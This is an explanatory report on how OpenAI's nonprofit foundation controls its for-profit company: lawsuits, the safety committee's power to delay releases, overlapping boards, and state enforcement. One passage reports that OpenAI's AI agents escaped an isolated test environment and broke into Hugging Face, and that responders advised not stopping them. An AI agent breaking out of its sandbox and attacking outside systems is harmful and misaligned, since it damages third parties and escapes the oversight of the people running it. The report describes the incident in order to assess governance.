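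Private lawsuits are a poor substitute because donors usually have no right to sue over the directors' duties. Musk, an early donor, got much further than most. He dropped his first suit in June 2024, filed a similar one that August and took it to a jury. Gadinis reported that on 18 May 2026 the jury found Musk had waited too long to sue, and that the judge said she would have dismissed the case herself. The trial produced useful testimony about the board's reasons in 2023, but no ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity.

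### The nonprofit's control since 2025

The October 2025 restructuring gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, more detailed rights over the new PBC. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a model's release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee and sits only on the nonprofit's board, so that at least one director does not have to weigh stockholders' returns.

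| Right | Terms | Known use by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the PBC's directors | Only the nonprofit appoints them. Holders of two-thirds of the other voting shares can remove up to a third of them in a year, but the nonprofit chooses their replacements | Two bank chief executives joined both boards in July |
| Stopping releases | The committee can act even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow a release | Two formal requests for delay |
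| Separate directors | By late October 2026, at least two directors must sit only on the nonprofit's board | Kolter, joined in September by Paul Christiano |

The power over releases has the best record. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had also delayed other models. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. This is encouraging, but delaying a release is a much smaller step than removing a chief executive and gives the staff little reason to threaten to leave.

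In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it was not required. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew of the earlier warning signs. This happened during testing, so the committee's power to stop a release would have come too late. The committee also oversees development, but it can only act on what it knows. The directors who dismissed Altman had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media, and their successors may be similarly uninformed.

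Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help with this oversight. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC does the AI research and ensures safety. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation into the hack. OpenAI also slowed some of its training afterwards, and said in *Path to Astra*, published in September, that its new model Astra needed stronger safeguards because it can find and exploit security flaws.

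The overlap between the boards is more openly disputed. Fried and Reiter quote OpenAI's stated reason for it, which is to avoid "fragmented governance" and let the mission and commercial success advance together. The two bankers who joined in July, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, sit on both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected their arrival with a possible stock market listing in 2027. Their banks are also significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year, counts only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors as separate from the PBC. It grades OpenAI as having met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

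Overlap has one advantage over the 2023 arrangement, since directors who sit on the company's board should hear more about the business. It is unclear whether they would act against the company's interests, though Christiano, an AI safety researcher, may be more willing to. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

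Outside enforcement has become quicker. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the hack, Bonta sued the company, alleging that it had misled the public and created a public nuisance (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. Bonta could bring similar claims against a company with no charity above it, so the case may do little to clarify how much control the nonprofit has.

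No contested dismissal like Altman's has yet tested the new structure. The nonprofit is much richer now, with a 26% stake worth nearly $200 billion, but its value still depends on the staff. Microsoft owns 27%, and employees and other investors own the remaining 47%, with their profits no longer capped. If OpenAI lists its shares, any dismissal will affect the share price within minutes.
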